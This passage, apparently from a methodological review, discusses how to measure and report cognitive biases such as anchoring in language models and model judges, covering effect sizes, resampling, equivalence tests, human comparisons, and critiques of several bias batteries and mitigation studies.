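| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
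| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest raw shift but only the fourth-largest *d*. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest *d*, although its raw shift was about a third of Claude's. Dividing the raw shift by *d* gives a spread of about 1.6 points for Claude and 0.36 for Llama-3.2-3B. These figures are approximate because the researchers calculated *d* from a smaller set of replies.

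Part of this spread comes from differences between the answers that the judges scored. Adding some very good and very bad answers to the benchmark would probably increase the spread and reduce *d*, even if the record still lowered every score by the same amount. Lowering the temperature usually reduces the spread, because it makes replies less random. If a model gives identical answers throughout, as some did in the smartwatch study, the spread is zero and *d* is undefined.

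Ranking the models by change in acceptance gives another order. Llama-3.2-3B's scores moved far relative to their usual spread, but few crossed the threshold. For a company that uses the judge to accept or reject work, Claude's 22-point drop in acceptance matters more than its results on the other two measures. The increases for the last two models in the table could be due to chance.

Readers should also check which standard deviation (SD) a study used to calculate *d*. Kraishan reports a *d* of 1.89 for anchoring, far larger than any value in the judge study. The average shift was 0.163 of the scale, or about 1.6 points out of 10. Kraishan presumably divided this shift by the SD across the five anchoring items. If so, *d* would measure how consistent the effect was between items rather than how large it was relative to the variation in single replies.

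A report should give the raw shift or the index first and add *d* where it helps. If it gives *d*, it should also give the SD, so readers can recover the shift.

### What an average hides

Positive and negative effects on different items can cancel out when averaged. For example, effects of +0.3 and −0.3 average to 0, but their average absolute value is 0.3. A report should therefore include both averages.

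For example, Kraishan's average signed score was negative for every model at every reasoning limit, ranging from −0.23 to −0.10. This average hides the positive anchoring scores described earlier.

Absolute effects have the opposite weakness, because chance variation always makes them larger than zero. Suppose the cue has no effect and the standard error of each item's measured effect is 0.05. About half of the measured effects will be positive and half negative, so the signed average will be close to 0. The expected absolute value is:

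0.05 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.04

Collecting fewer replies per condition adds noise, which raises the average absolute effect. If ten replies per condition give a standard error of 0.05, one reply gives about 0.16, and noise alone then produces an average absolute effect of about 0.13. A model tested with one reply per condition could look three times as biased as an identical model tested with ten.

To measure this noise, the designer can run the control condition twice and calculate the absolute difference between the two runs' answers to each item. If this difference averages 0.04 between the two control runs and 0.05 between the cue and control conditions, there is little sign of an effect. The check works best when both comparisons use the same number of replies and the answers vary about equally.

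Extreme answers cause a different problem, because they shift some averages more than others. Suppose a model estimates the river's length at 200 km in nine replies and 2,000 km in the tenth. The ordinary mean is 380 km, the median is 200 km, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 252 km. The log index can be calculated from any of these, so the designer should choose one before the main run.

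The same choice arises when combining items, which is why Bose reported a median index. If 96 items had an index of 0.95 and four had an index of 1,000, the median would be 0.95, but the mean would be about 41, which describes none of the items. However, the median can miss an effect that appears in fewer than half of the items. If the index is 0 on 60 items and 1 on the other 40, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4.

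Deleting extreme answers can remove part of the effect. Bose's model gave its few enormous estimates after implausibly small anchors, so they were reactions to the anchor, not unrelated errors. Reporting the mean, the median and the share of extreme answers together avoids having to decide which answers to exclude. When an average has to exclude some answers, the same exclusion rule should apply in every condition.

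### How many observations there really are

More replies per item can't make up for too few items, as we saw when choosing scenarios. How much extra replies help depends on the within-item correlation, which is the share of variation in single-reply effects that comes from differences between items.

With *m* replies per item and a within-item correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is:

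effective number = total replies / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

For 50 items with 10 replies each and a correlation of 0.5 between replies to the same item, the effective number of replies is 500/5.5, or about 91. Collecting 100 replies per item would raise the total to 5,000 but the effective number to only 99. Using 100 items with 5 replies each would keep the total at 500 and raise the effective number to 167.

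Treating the original 500 replies as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.3. A test with an intended false-positive rate of 5% would then have an actual rate of about 40%.

The judge study avoids this mistake by treating its 20 tasks, rather than its 185,271 usable replies, as the units of analysis. It averaged the shifts at the four temperatures for each task, then averaged the 20 results. This gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a 95% interval of roughly ±0.45 points. Treating all its replies as independent would have given about ±0.05, which overstates how precisely 20 tasks can show how Claude judges texts in general.

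The researchers calculated the intervals with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Each bootstrap sample drew five tasks from each category with replacement, so some tasks appeared more than once and others not at all. Every selected task kept its results at all four temperatures. They recalculated the average shift 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

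The same method works for an anchoring benchmark. A designer with 50 items draws 50 with replacement and keeps all the conditions and replies for each. Items built on the same scenario should stay together, as when Jhang drew whole scenarios. Resampling individual replies would repeat the original mistake of treating them as independent.

With few items, the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow. With five tasks per category, they are about 11% too narrow. If the judge study's intervals were widened to correct for this, those for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B would include zero, since both end at −0.001. The other five negative results would remain.

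Kraishan had the same problem with five items per bias and used a *t* distribution, which allows for uncertainty in an SD estimated from so few values. An average then has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 2, to be significant at the 5% level.

An analysis that accounts for differences between items can still treat them as too similar. Kraishan tested whether GPT-5.1's absolute bias changed as it reasoned more. A statistical model that let each item have its own average bias found a significant increase (*p* = 0.018), but a test on the 30 separate item trends did not (*p* = 0.184). The results probably differ because the first analysis assumed the same trend for every item, and so underestimated how much the result depended on which items were in the test.

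### Subtracting within items

Comparing each item's scores with and without the cue makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose a judge gives four texts control scores of 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0, then scores of 1.8, 2.7, 3.8 and 4.7 with the cue. The average shift is −0.25. If we treat the eight scores as two unrelated groups, the standard error is about 0.90, because the texts differ so much in quality. If we instead calculate the shift for each text, the shifts range from −0.2 to −0.3, and the standard error falls to about 0.03.

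This is called a paired analysis, and it works because a text's quality affects both of its scores equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The individual replies usually don't form pairs, however. The 17th reply in the control condition has no connection to the 17th reply with the cue, and in the judge study, replies with the same number did not share a random seed. The designer should therefore average each text's replies within each condition before subtracting.

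### Variation between wordings

Repeating a prompt doesn't show whether a different wording would give the same result. Pagliaro examined this problem in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models: A Systematic Quantitative Assessment and Debiasing Analysis* (*Electronics*, 2026). According to Bose, it tested eleven biases in eight models and separated statistical uncertainty from uncertainty due to the wording of the prompts. The wording was the larger source for most biases.

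Many of the effects were not significant in a cautious test that treated each wording as one observation, but they were significant in a separate analysis of the individual trials. Bose also reports that the sunk-cost effects were weak to negligible in all eight models, and that anchoring was weak on factual quantities.

Both analyses can be correct. Suppose five wordings of an anchoring test give indices of −0.04, 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, for an average of 0.11. With thousands of replies, the average for these five prompts might be accurate to within 0.02, so it is clearly above zero. But if we treat the five wordings as a sample of all the ways to ask the question, the 95% interval for the average is about −0.04 to 0.26, which includes zero.

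An analysis across trials supports the claim that the tested prompts move the model's answers on average. Benchmark users usually want to know what to expect from a new prompt, which requires an analysis across wordings. Designers should write several wordings for each item and report the range of effects across them alongside the average. They should also run the control condition in every wording, because otherwise a wording that raises all estimates would look like an effect of the cue.

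### Testing many effects at once

A benchmark that tests several biases in several models can find effects by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme when there is no effect, is below 0.05. If a researcher ran 45 independent tests and none of the effects existed, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 90%.

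Jhang limits this risk with Holm's method, which checks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, starting with the strictest threshold. For three tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the last below 0.05. The procedure stops at the first failure. One of Jhang's hindsight tests passed, with a *p*-value of 0.0108 against a threshold of 0.0167.

Jhang applied the method separately to each experiment in each model. This limits the chance of a false result to 5% within each of these groups, but the chance of at least one across all the groups is higher. The groups have to be fixed in advance, because a researcher who chose them later could make the standard easier to meet by splitting one large group into several small ones.

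### The smallest effect that matters

A large enough benchmark can detect effects too small to matter, so researchers set a smallest effect of interest before they see the data. Jhang's threshold was 0.10 for anchoring indices and 5 percentage points for most other tests. For the river anchors of 300 and 133 km, an index of 0.10 means the estimate after the high anchor is about 8% above the estimate after the low one.

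The right threshold depends on the use. For a model judge, the designer could work out what shift in the score would change more than 1% of decisions. An 8% difference in the length of a river might be harmless in a travel guide, but an 8% difference in the estimated cost of a bridge would not be.

Jhang planned 120 tests, 20 for each of six model configurations, and 45 remained after the trial runs. Twelve of these were significant when Jhang used only items with complete answers, and 11 were still confirmed after the check for missing answers. None of the 11 was an anchoring test, and in ten of them the estimated effect was smaller than the threshold. In one hindsight test, for example, the confirmed shift for Gemini 3.8 Flash was only 0.85 percentage points.

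Only one result was clearly larger than the 5-point threshold. In that test, the prompt told gpt-oss-120b that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely that outcome was, so the correct answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one number increased the model's error by 10.68 points (interval 7.61 to 13.81). The same change reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.19 points (interval 1.08 to 7.35). The format clearly affected Claude's error, but the effect could have been smaller or larger than the threshold.

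A headline of "11 of 45 effects confirmed" might have led readers to think that a quarter of the effects tested were important. Reporting each estimate with its interval and the threshold prevents this, and also shows that the one large effect was an increase in error caused by a format that was supposed to help.

### When the result is not significant

The other 34 tests do not show that the effects were absent. A test can miss an effect because it has too few items, the answers vary too much, or the effect runs in an unexpected direction. The last of these happened in Jhang's study, where some tests were designed to detect only shifts in the direction found in people. In six of those tests, the answers showed signs of a shift in the opposite direction.

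Four of these six concerned hindsight. Jhang told the models the outcome, then asked them to ignore it and give the prediction they would have made from the situation alone. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower ratings than when they predicted without being told the outcome, which is the opposite of hindsight bias. Jhang reports these as descriptive results because the planned tests could not confirm them.

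To support a claim that an effect is too small to matter, researchers need an equivalence test. They use it to test the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the threshold in one direction or the other, rather than the usual assumption that the effect is zero. With a threshold of 0.10, the data have to provide evidence that the index is both above −0.10 and below 0.10. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between those values.

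Jhang's two non-significant results for random anchors show the difference. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from −0.069 to 0.098, just fits within the limits, so an equivalence test would probably have succeeded. The interval for gpt-oss-120b, from −0.94 to 0.98, is compatible with almost complete anchoring, no anchoring, and a strong pull in the opposite direction. Calling both models "not significantly anchored" would be true but hide how little the test revealed about gpt-oss-120b. Jhang had not planned an equivalence test, so even the Claude result is only a reason to run one.

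An effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. If the smallest shift of interest in the judge study had been 0.1 points, the intervals for Llama-3.3-70B (−0.050 to −0.001) and Llama-3.1-8B (−0.054 to 0.038) would both have been within the limits of ±0.1 points. Only the interval for Llama-3.3-70B excludes zero, so only its average shift is statistically significant, but both shifts would have been too small to matter in practice.

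The number of independent observations also affects the upper limit on a rate. In most conditions, Bose's model never continued a failing project in 160 replies, and Bose gives an upper limit of 2.3% for the true rate. That limit assumes 160 independent replies, but they came from 20 runs of eight items. If replies to the same item always agreed, there would be only eight independent observations, and the same formula would give an upper limit of about 32%. The correct limit is probably between these figures, and a bootstrap can't find it, because resampling a set of zeros always gives zero.

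### Comparing with people

Researchers often compare a model's score with a result from human participants. Before running the models, Bose chose a human reference value for each effect, such as 0.49 for the anchoring index and 0.35 for favouritism towards one's own group. These values help readers judge whether a score is large, but they are less definite than they look.

The anchoring index has no single human value. It is 20/55, or about 0.36, in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment and 0.61 in the human experiment that Lou and Sun used. The index depends on what participants know and which anchors they see. Jacowitz and Kahneman set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of a separate group's estimates, while Jhang set them at a fixed distance from the true answer. An index of 0.49 under Jhang's design would therefore not mean that a model was as susceptible to anchoring as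 people are.

To compare people and models fairly, a researcher would give both the same questions, anchors, instructions and answer format, and calculate the index the same way for both. The two groups could still differ in what they know, so the researcher should also compare their control answers.

Human averages come from many different people, whereas a benchmark usually samples one model repeatedly, so equal averages can reflect different behaviour. A human conformity rate of 37% could come from some people who nearly always follow the group and others who never do. A model with the same rate might follow the group in about 37% of its attempts at every question.

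For some experiments, this difference makes the score meaningless. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences (the false-consensus effect). Bose asked a model to state a preference and estimate the share of others who would agree, then compared the estimate with the actual share among repeated samples of the same model. The samples agreed with each other far more than a human group would, but the model's estimates stayed near modest majorities, so it seemed to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points. Bose treats this as a flaw in the comparison and suggests comparing the estimates with an outside population instead.

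Bose originally planned to combine the direction and size of each effect into one score for how closely the model matched people. The score would have counted a result as a match if it fell within a fixed distance of the human value. But any distance wide enough to be fair to all five effects was too wide to separate good matches from bad ones, so Bose dropped the score.

A benchmark meant to measure error should not use human values as the target. A model with an anchoring index of 0.2 for random anchors is biased even if the human index is 0.49. Human values are useful mainly when someone wants a model to simulate people.

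### A model results table

The table uses invented numbers to show how a benchmark could report anchoring in one model. They assume 50 items, ten replies per condition, four wordings and a smallest effect of interest of 0.10, set before the main run. In two runs of the control condition, noise alone gave an average absolute index of 0.04. The intervals come from resampling whole items.

| Test | Average log index (95% interval) | Median | Average absolute index | Range across wordings | Reading |
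|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison question, random anchor | 0.16 (0.11 to 0.21) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.22 | Bias large enough to matter |
| Comparison question, reference book | 0.52 (0.44 to 0.60) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.58 | Large effect, possibly justified |
| Source selectivity | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.44) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.43 | Response depends on the source |
| Passing mention, random anchor | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.01 | Too small to matter |
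| Earlier turn, random anchor | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.06) | 0.01 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.07 | Small on average, but items move in both directions |
| Document, random anchor | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Bias present, but too small to matter |
| User's suggestion, random anchor | 0.07 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.01 | 0.35 | −0.10 to 0.21 | Unsettled, more items needed |

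## From a score to a claim about a model

In the invented results table, random anchors in comparison questions had an average index of 0.16 across 50 items. That is good evidence about those items and similar ones. It is weaker evidence that the model is prone to anchoring in general, and it provides very little evidence about the cost estimates a company plans to get from the model.

### Five claims

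The table lists five claims that researchers make from bias scores, ordered roughly by how far they go beyond the data.

| Claim | Example | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt moved this model | "A random 300 km raised its estimate for this river" | A matched control and repeated replies |
| This kind of cue moves the model across items | "Random anchors in comparison questions move its estimates" | Many independent items and several wordings |
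| The model has a general susceptibility | "It is prone to anchoring" | Similar results for other pathways, formats and settings, and agreement between different tests |
| The model shares a human bias | "It anchors as people do" | The same test on people, and an effect that grows and shrinks under the same conditions in both |
| The model will decide badly in use | "Old figures in our files will spoil its cost estimates" | How often the cue occurs in the job, how many decisions it changes, and what those changes cost |

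Any claim that uses the word "bias" also needs a reason why the cue should have moved the answer less, or not at all.

The order is not strict, because a model can make bad decisions in use without being generally susceptible to a bias. For example, if irrelevant numbers influence a model only when they appear in documents, that is still a problem for a company that uses it to read documents.

Bose warns that a model can produce the response pattern of a human effect without having the bias. For example, gpt-oss-120b's near-human conformity rate depended on the prompt naming the experiment.

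Simple arithmetic helps with the claim about use. Suppose a model reviews 10,000 cost estimates a year, 2% of the files contain an irrelevant figure, and that figure changes 10% of the decisions on those files. Anchoring then changes 20 decisions a year, or 10 if staff catch half of them. If the model gets another 500 wrong for other reasons, anchoring is probably not the company's main concern, unless those 10 are unusually expensive.

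A company could test this directly by adding an irrelevant figure to a random half of its past files and comparing the model's decisions with the known outcomes. The Infobip study of model judges ran a similar test, repeating 222 compliance decisions with and without an earlier label. Because all of those labels were wrong, the test could show the harm from following them but not the benefit of following correct ones.

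### Three large batteries

None of the three batteries below compares its scores with outcomes in a deployed system.

| Battery | Design | Main findings | Strongest supportable claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malberg and colleagues | 30 biases, 20 models, 30,000 tests with paired prompts | Most biases appear in most models, with no clear link to size or capability | These changes of wording move these models' answers in management scenarios |
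| *The Bias is in the Details* | 8 biases, 45 models, 220 scenario templates, 2.8 million replies | Between 17.8% and 57.3% of a model's answers are biased; larger models and detailed prompts usually do better | These models often choose the answers that the researchers labelled as biased |
| *CogBias* | 4 families of bias, 3 models, plus probes and steering in two of them | All three models show biases, and probes can tell biasing from debiasing prompts | The order of two options often decides which one these models choose |

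Malberg and colleagues have the best controls for testing a claim about a kind of cue. In their anchoring test, a manager decides what share of a resource to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. In one scenario, the resource is a telecommunications company's budget for promoting a new service. The control prompt asks for the allocation, while the test prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The models' average anchoring scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1.

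These scores show an effect but do not establish a bias. The test prompt never describes the 87% as random, and there is no correct share of a budget to spend on promotion. A manager asked this question might reasonably infer that someone is considering a share that large.

Their test of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, could give a model a worse bias score for making the more profitable choice. The model chooses between a certain gain of *a* and a gamble with an even chance of winning *λa* or losing *a*, where *λ* is greater than 2. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as more profitable on average, but its average value is (*λ* − 1)*a*/2, which is greater than *a* only when *λ* is above 3. If *a* is $100 and *λ* is 2.5, the gamble is worth $75 on average, less than the certain $100. The actual tests may have used only values above 3, but even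 then, a preference for the certain gain could reflect a general dislike of risk rather than loss aversion.

A manual check of 300 tests found only three with flaws that could affect their logic. But the check mainly covered how GPT-4o had filled in the blanks in the templates, so it was unlikely to catch a fault in a template itself.

*The Bias is in the Details* has a similar difficulty with representativeness, which it defines as judging how likely something is by how well it fits expectations. In its example, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt. The paper counts picking the person in dress trousers as the therapist as bias, because it considers each person equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls far more often than therapists do, so the clothes are good evidence. Models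 did worse on representativeness than on any of the other seven biases, and part of that result may reflect sensible reasoning.

The main text also doesn't describe a version of the scenarios without the cue. Each scenario appears at five levels of detail, and a program classifies each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated. In one example, the model reads that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and is then asked how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchoring. That answer is wrong, since more than 20 million people live there, but without a control we can't tell whether the 130,000 caused the mistake. The battery's 2.8 million replies therefore give little support even to the claim that a cue changed a model's answers.

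### What random answers would score

Both batteries can give a good score to a model whose answers are confused. The resistance score in *The Bias is in the Details* is the share of answers that are not biased, so it counts unrelated answers as resistance. On a question with three options, one of them biased, random guessing would score about 0.67, close to the 0.656 that GPT-4.1 mini scored on anchoring.

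Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose options at random. Its positive and negative scores cancelled out, as they should. But when they ignored the direction of each score, the program's average was 0.54, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the real models. By that measure, the random program was the most biased. Llama 3.2 1B tied for the lowest average, although it failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests.

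The high score for random answers comes partly from the formula, which in its most common form is:

score = *k* × (*a*₁ − *a*₂) / max(*a*₁, *a*₂)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the numbers of the two chosen options, and *k* is +1 or −1 depending on the order of the options. A move between options 1 and 2 has size 0.5, but a move between options 9 and 10 has size only 0.1. Kraishan, who used scenarios from the same battery, divided every shift by the same number, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

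If both batteries measure a general susceptibility to anchoring, they should rank models similarly. Comparing the rankings is one check of construct validity, which is whether a score measures the trait it is named after. Eight models appear in both batteries under the same name.

| Model | Anchoring score in Malberg and colleagues | Biased answers to anchoring questions in *The Bias is in the Details* |
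|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.63 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 45.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.36 | 40.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.33 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.15 | 35.7% |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.16. With eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.62, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction is still possible. But there is no sign in the data that the two tests measure the same trait. Qwen2.5 72B is among the most anchored of the eight in one battery and the least anchored in the other.

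### Probes inside the model

*CogBias* combines existing datasets and takes its judgement tests from Malberg and colleagues. In one test, the model estimates how likely a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products is to succeed. The version with the cue adds that a similar line recently raised another company's market share by 25%. This is relevant evidence, so a higher estimate would be reasonable. *CogBias* describes its tasks as having computable correct answers, but on these tests it scores accuracy as agreement with the model's own answer to the control version.

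Its test of answer order is more convincing. Each model compared 100 pairs of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer both times in 30% of pairs, Llama-3.3-70B in 56% and Qwen2.5-72B in 66%. An answer's position is unrelated to its quality, so these choices are hard to defend, although they matter little when the two answers are almost equally good.

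The researchers then used probes to look for the biases inside Llama and Qwen. These probes were simple classifiers that sorted prompts into two groups using the model's activations. In the first attempt, one group of prompts contained a debiasing instruction and the other did not. The probes were more than 99% accurate, even in the earliest layer of the model. The researchers rightly concluded that the probes had detected the instruction rather than a bias.

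In its second attempt, *CogBias* included a passage of guidance in every prompt. For judgement biases, one passage said that similar past cases are often a reliable guide to future performance, and the other said that they are not. The probes averaged 97.8% accuracy across the four families, and the paper concludes that models encode cognitive biases as directions in their activations.

This conclusion goes too far, because the probes still only had to identify which passage the prompt contained. Their training labels did not record whether the model's answer was biased. The researchers' own warning sign, that even the earliest layers separate the passages well, also remained. For judgement biases, accuracy averaged 99.82% across all 80 layers, so no layer could have scored below 85.6%, even if it accounted for all the errors.

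A better test would run the same prompt many times at a temperature above 0 and sort the replies by whether the cue shifted the answer. If a probe could predict the shift before the model answered, including on new items, it would be detecting something related to the bias itself.

### Do stronger models anchor less?

Jhang notes that earlier studies conflict on whether more capable models show less anchoring. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, while Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models. Results from the batteries also conflict. In *The Bias is in the Details*, resistance to anchoring rose from 0.563 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.761 for the largest. In Malberg and colleagues, the anchoring score rose from 0.35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.40 for GPT-4o mini and 0.60 for GPT-4o.

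Stronger models can recall more facts, so an anchor is less useful to them in a factual question. They have no such advantage when choosing a promotion budget, which has no correct answer. This would explain why size helps in some tests and not in others. Owusu and Feldman's finding that confident answers move less supports part of this explanation, but their study did not compare strong and weak models on questions where both were equally uncertain.

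*The Bias is in the Details* gives its headline figure two different meanings. The abstract states that models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases, while the conclusion states that they can reduce susceptibility by up to 39.5%. The scores for individual models are clearer. In the Qwen2.5 family, average resistance across all eight biases rose from 0.427 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.694 at 32 billion, and was the same at 72 billion.

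The table separates the explanations with some direct evidence from those that are still conjecture. It also covers the conflict over the status quo.

| Possible explanation | Status |
|---|---|
| Stronger models know more answers, so factual tests leave them less room to anchor | Partly tested: confidence predicts smaller shifts, but not in a matched comparison of strong and weak models |
| Ignoring the direction of scores mixes bias with inconsistency | Confirmed as a flaw by the random program, but its part in the conflict is conjecture |
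| The smallest models look resistant because many of their answers are unusable or unrelated | Conjecture, although Llama 3.2 1B fits it |
| Stronger models make more use of informative hints | Conjecture |
| Status quo prompts combine labels, defaults and endorsements | Partly tested: Jhang separated these cues but did not rerun the earlier prompts |
| The status quo studies tested different models | Conjecture |

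A researcher could test whether a model's strength itself matters by taking several sizes of one model family and choosing questions on which all of them are equally uncertain. Each question would need a random anchor and a plausible one. If the larger models still followed random anchors less, greater knowledge could not explain the difference.

### Status quo or change

It also remains unclear why models preferred change in Malberg and colleagues' study but the status quo in Horton and colleagues' study. Jhang confirmed no effect of random labels or defaults, which suggests that the information in a label or default matters but does not explain the opposite preferences.

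A researcher could first run both sets of prompts on the same models. If the results were still opposite, the prompts would have to be the cause, and the researcher could move the labels, defaults and endorsements from one set to the other, one at a time. If the results agreed, the original conflict probably came from the choice of models.

Malberg and colleagues also found a strongly negative score for the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. They interpret both negative scores as a preference for change. But models may have learned the common advice to sell losing investments and keep winning ones, which would produce the same disposition score without a general preference for change.

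### Profiles and single scores

Bose argues for replacing a single "susceptibility" score with a profile that gives each effect's direction, its size relative to the human result, and whether it depends on naming the experiment or using the textbook version. A single score would hide how differently gpt-oss-120b behaved in the tests of conformity, anchoring and sunk cost. It would also hide that one sentence about the model's personality removed, weakened or reversed an effect, depending on which effect it was. The evidence is narrow because most of it comes from that one model.

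In the battery by Malberg and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have similar average scores across the 30 biases if we ignore the direction of the scores, but their scores on individual biases are very different.

| Bias | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| In-group bias (favouring one's own group) | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Survivorship bias (judging by successes and overlooking failures) | 0.79 | 0.30 |
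| Bandwagon effect (following the majority) | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Anchoring | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **Average of all 30 biases, ignoring direction** | **0.37** | **0.32** |

A company that wanted help assessing job applicants would care about the first row, while an investor studying successful start-ups would care about the second. The averages would slightly favour GPT-4o mini for both uses, but on these scores GPT-4o is the better choice for assessing applicants.

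A single score is still useful for deciding where to look more closely. Suppose a company reruns its benchmark five times on the same version of a model and gets scores between 0.17 and 0.19. If the next version scores 0.26, something has probably changed, and the company can check the profile to see what. The company can also use the score to choose ten models out of 40 for a full evaluation. This may exclude some good models, but that may be acceptable in exchange for running 30 fewer full evaluations.

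This use of a single score is defensible under a few conditions:

- Every model or version gets the same items, settings and scoring.
- The designer sets the weights in advance to reflect the intended use.
- The report gives the share of unusable answers and the score that random answers would get.
- Each important component has its own limit, so a good average can't hide a serious weakness.
- Developers do not train their models on the items, a condition that Malberg and colleagues set for their own dataset.

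Even then, the score supports only a comparison between models on that benchmark. A drop from 0.26 to 0.18 does not mean that a model has become less biased in general, and a company should not choose between two models by comparing their average scores.

### What a mitigation must show

A mitigation can lower a bias score by making the model ignore all cues or by making it worse at the task. Evidence that a mitigation works should therefore show that irrelevant cues affect the model's answers less, that the model is no less accurate, and that it still responds properly to informative cues.

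The table gives invented results for four mitigations. The questions concern rivers for which the right weight on a guidebook is 0.5.

| | Index for random anchors (ideal: 0) | Index for the guidebook (ideal: 0.5) | Average error without a cue | Usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.30 | 0.55 | 20% | 99% |
| Mitigation A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 20% | 99% |
| Mitigation B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 20% | 99% |
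| Mitigation C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 45% | 99% |
| Mitigation D | 0.05 | 0.50 | 20% | 60% |

All four reduce the effect of random anchors equally, but only A is a clear improvement. B might be an instruction to ignore every number in the prompt, which also makes the model ignore the guidebook. C makes the model worse at estimating rivers, and D makes it fail to answer two-fifths of the questions.

Jhang similarly evaluates answer formats on three separate outcomes, which are fewer matches with the cue, more accurate probabilities and smaller shifts between contexts. The smaller response scales led to fewer matches with the cue but less accurate probabilities.

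The steering experiments in *CogBias* show why a mitigation also needs its own control. *CogBias* steered models by subtracting a learned "bias direction" from their activations, and reports that this reduced bias scores by 26% to 32%. But subtracting random directions at a fixed strength lowered the scores by about as much. For judgement biases in Llama, the fall was 0.121 with the learned direction and 0.111 with random ones. None of the eight comparisons between learned and random directions showed a significant difference, and random directions did slightly better in three. Disturbing the model seems to have been enough to lower its score, whatever the direction.

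A mitigation's effects on bias and on ability must also be measured using the same version of the mitigation. For Llama, the largest reductions in bias came at steering strengths between 1.6 and 3.0, but the tests that showed almost no loss of ability used a strength of 0.1, which lowered the bias scores by only 0.047 to 0.087. For Qwen, the ability tests used much stronger steering against judgement biases, and average accuracy across 25 benchmarks fell by 19 percentage points.

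In an early trial, the researchers asked the model ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France and the sum of 2 + 2. Accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. Strengths between 3 and 8 brought the bias scores to zero, but they also made the model useless, since it could no longer answer any of these questions correctly.

Instructions are easier to test, but the designer should still add them to both the control and the test prompt. *CogBias* also tried telling models to think carefully and rely on objective facts, and reports that this made judgement biases worse. It measured bias by how often the answers matched those from the control prompt. Suppose a model gives a product a 60% chance of success without a cue and 70% with one. An instruction that makes the model more cautious might lower both answers to 50%. The cue then has no effect,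 but comparing the new 50% with the old 60% would suggest a bias of 10 points.

In the printed example for response-order bias, the debiasing version adds a note that the options are in random order, but it also reorders them, moving "Get better" from first to last. A model that always prefers "Get better" would therefore choose the first option less often, even if it ignored the note. This may explain some of the large improvement that *CogBias* reports for these questions.

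*The Bias is in the Details* reports that average resistance to bias rose from 0.610 to 0.655 with more detailed prompts. But the more detailed prompts often also included instructions to be objective, accurate or fair, so the extra detail may not have caused the improvement. The change also varied by bias. Resistance to availability bias (judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind) rose from 0.722 to 0.866, while resistance to overattribution (explaining people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances) fell from 0.667 to 0.539.

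The study scored bias separately from correctness, so these figures do not show whether the answers became more accurate. In the question about the electrician and the therapist, a more detailed prompt could raise the score by leading the model to answer "it could be either", even though the clothes are evidence. A designer can check for this by adding items with stronger evidence, such as a toolbox or an electrician's licence. If the model still answers "it could be either", the prompt is making it ignore evidence.
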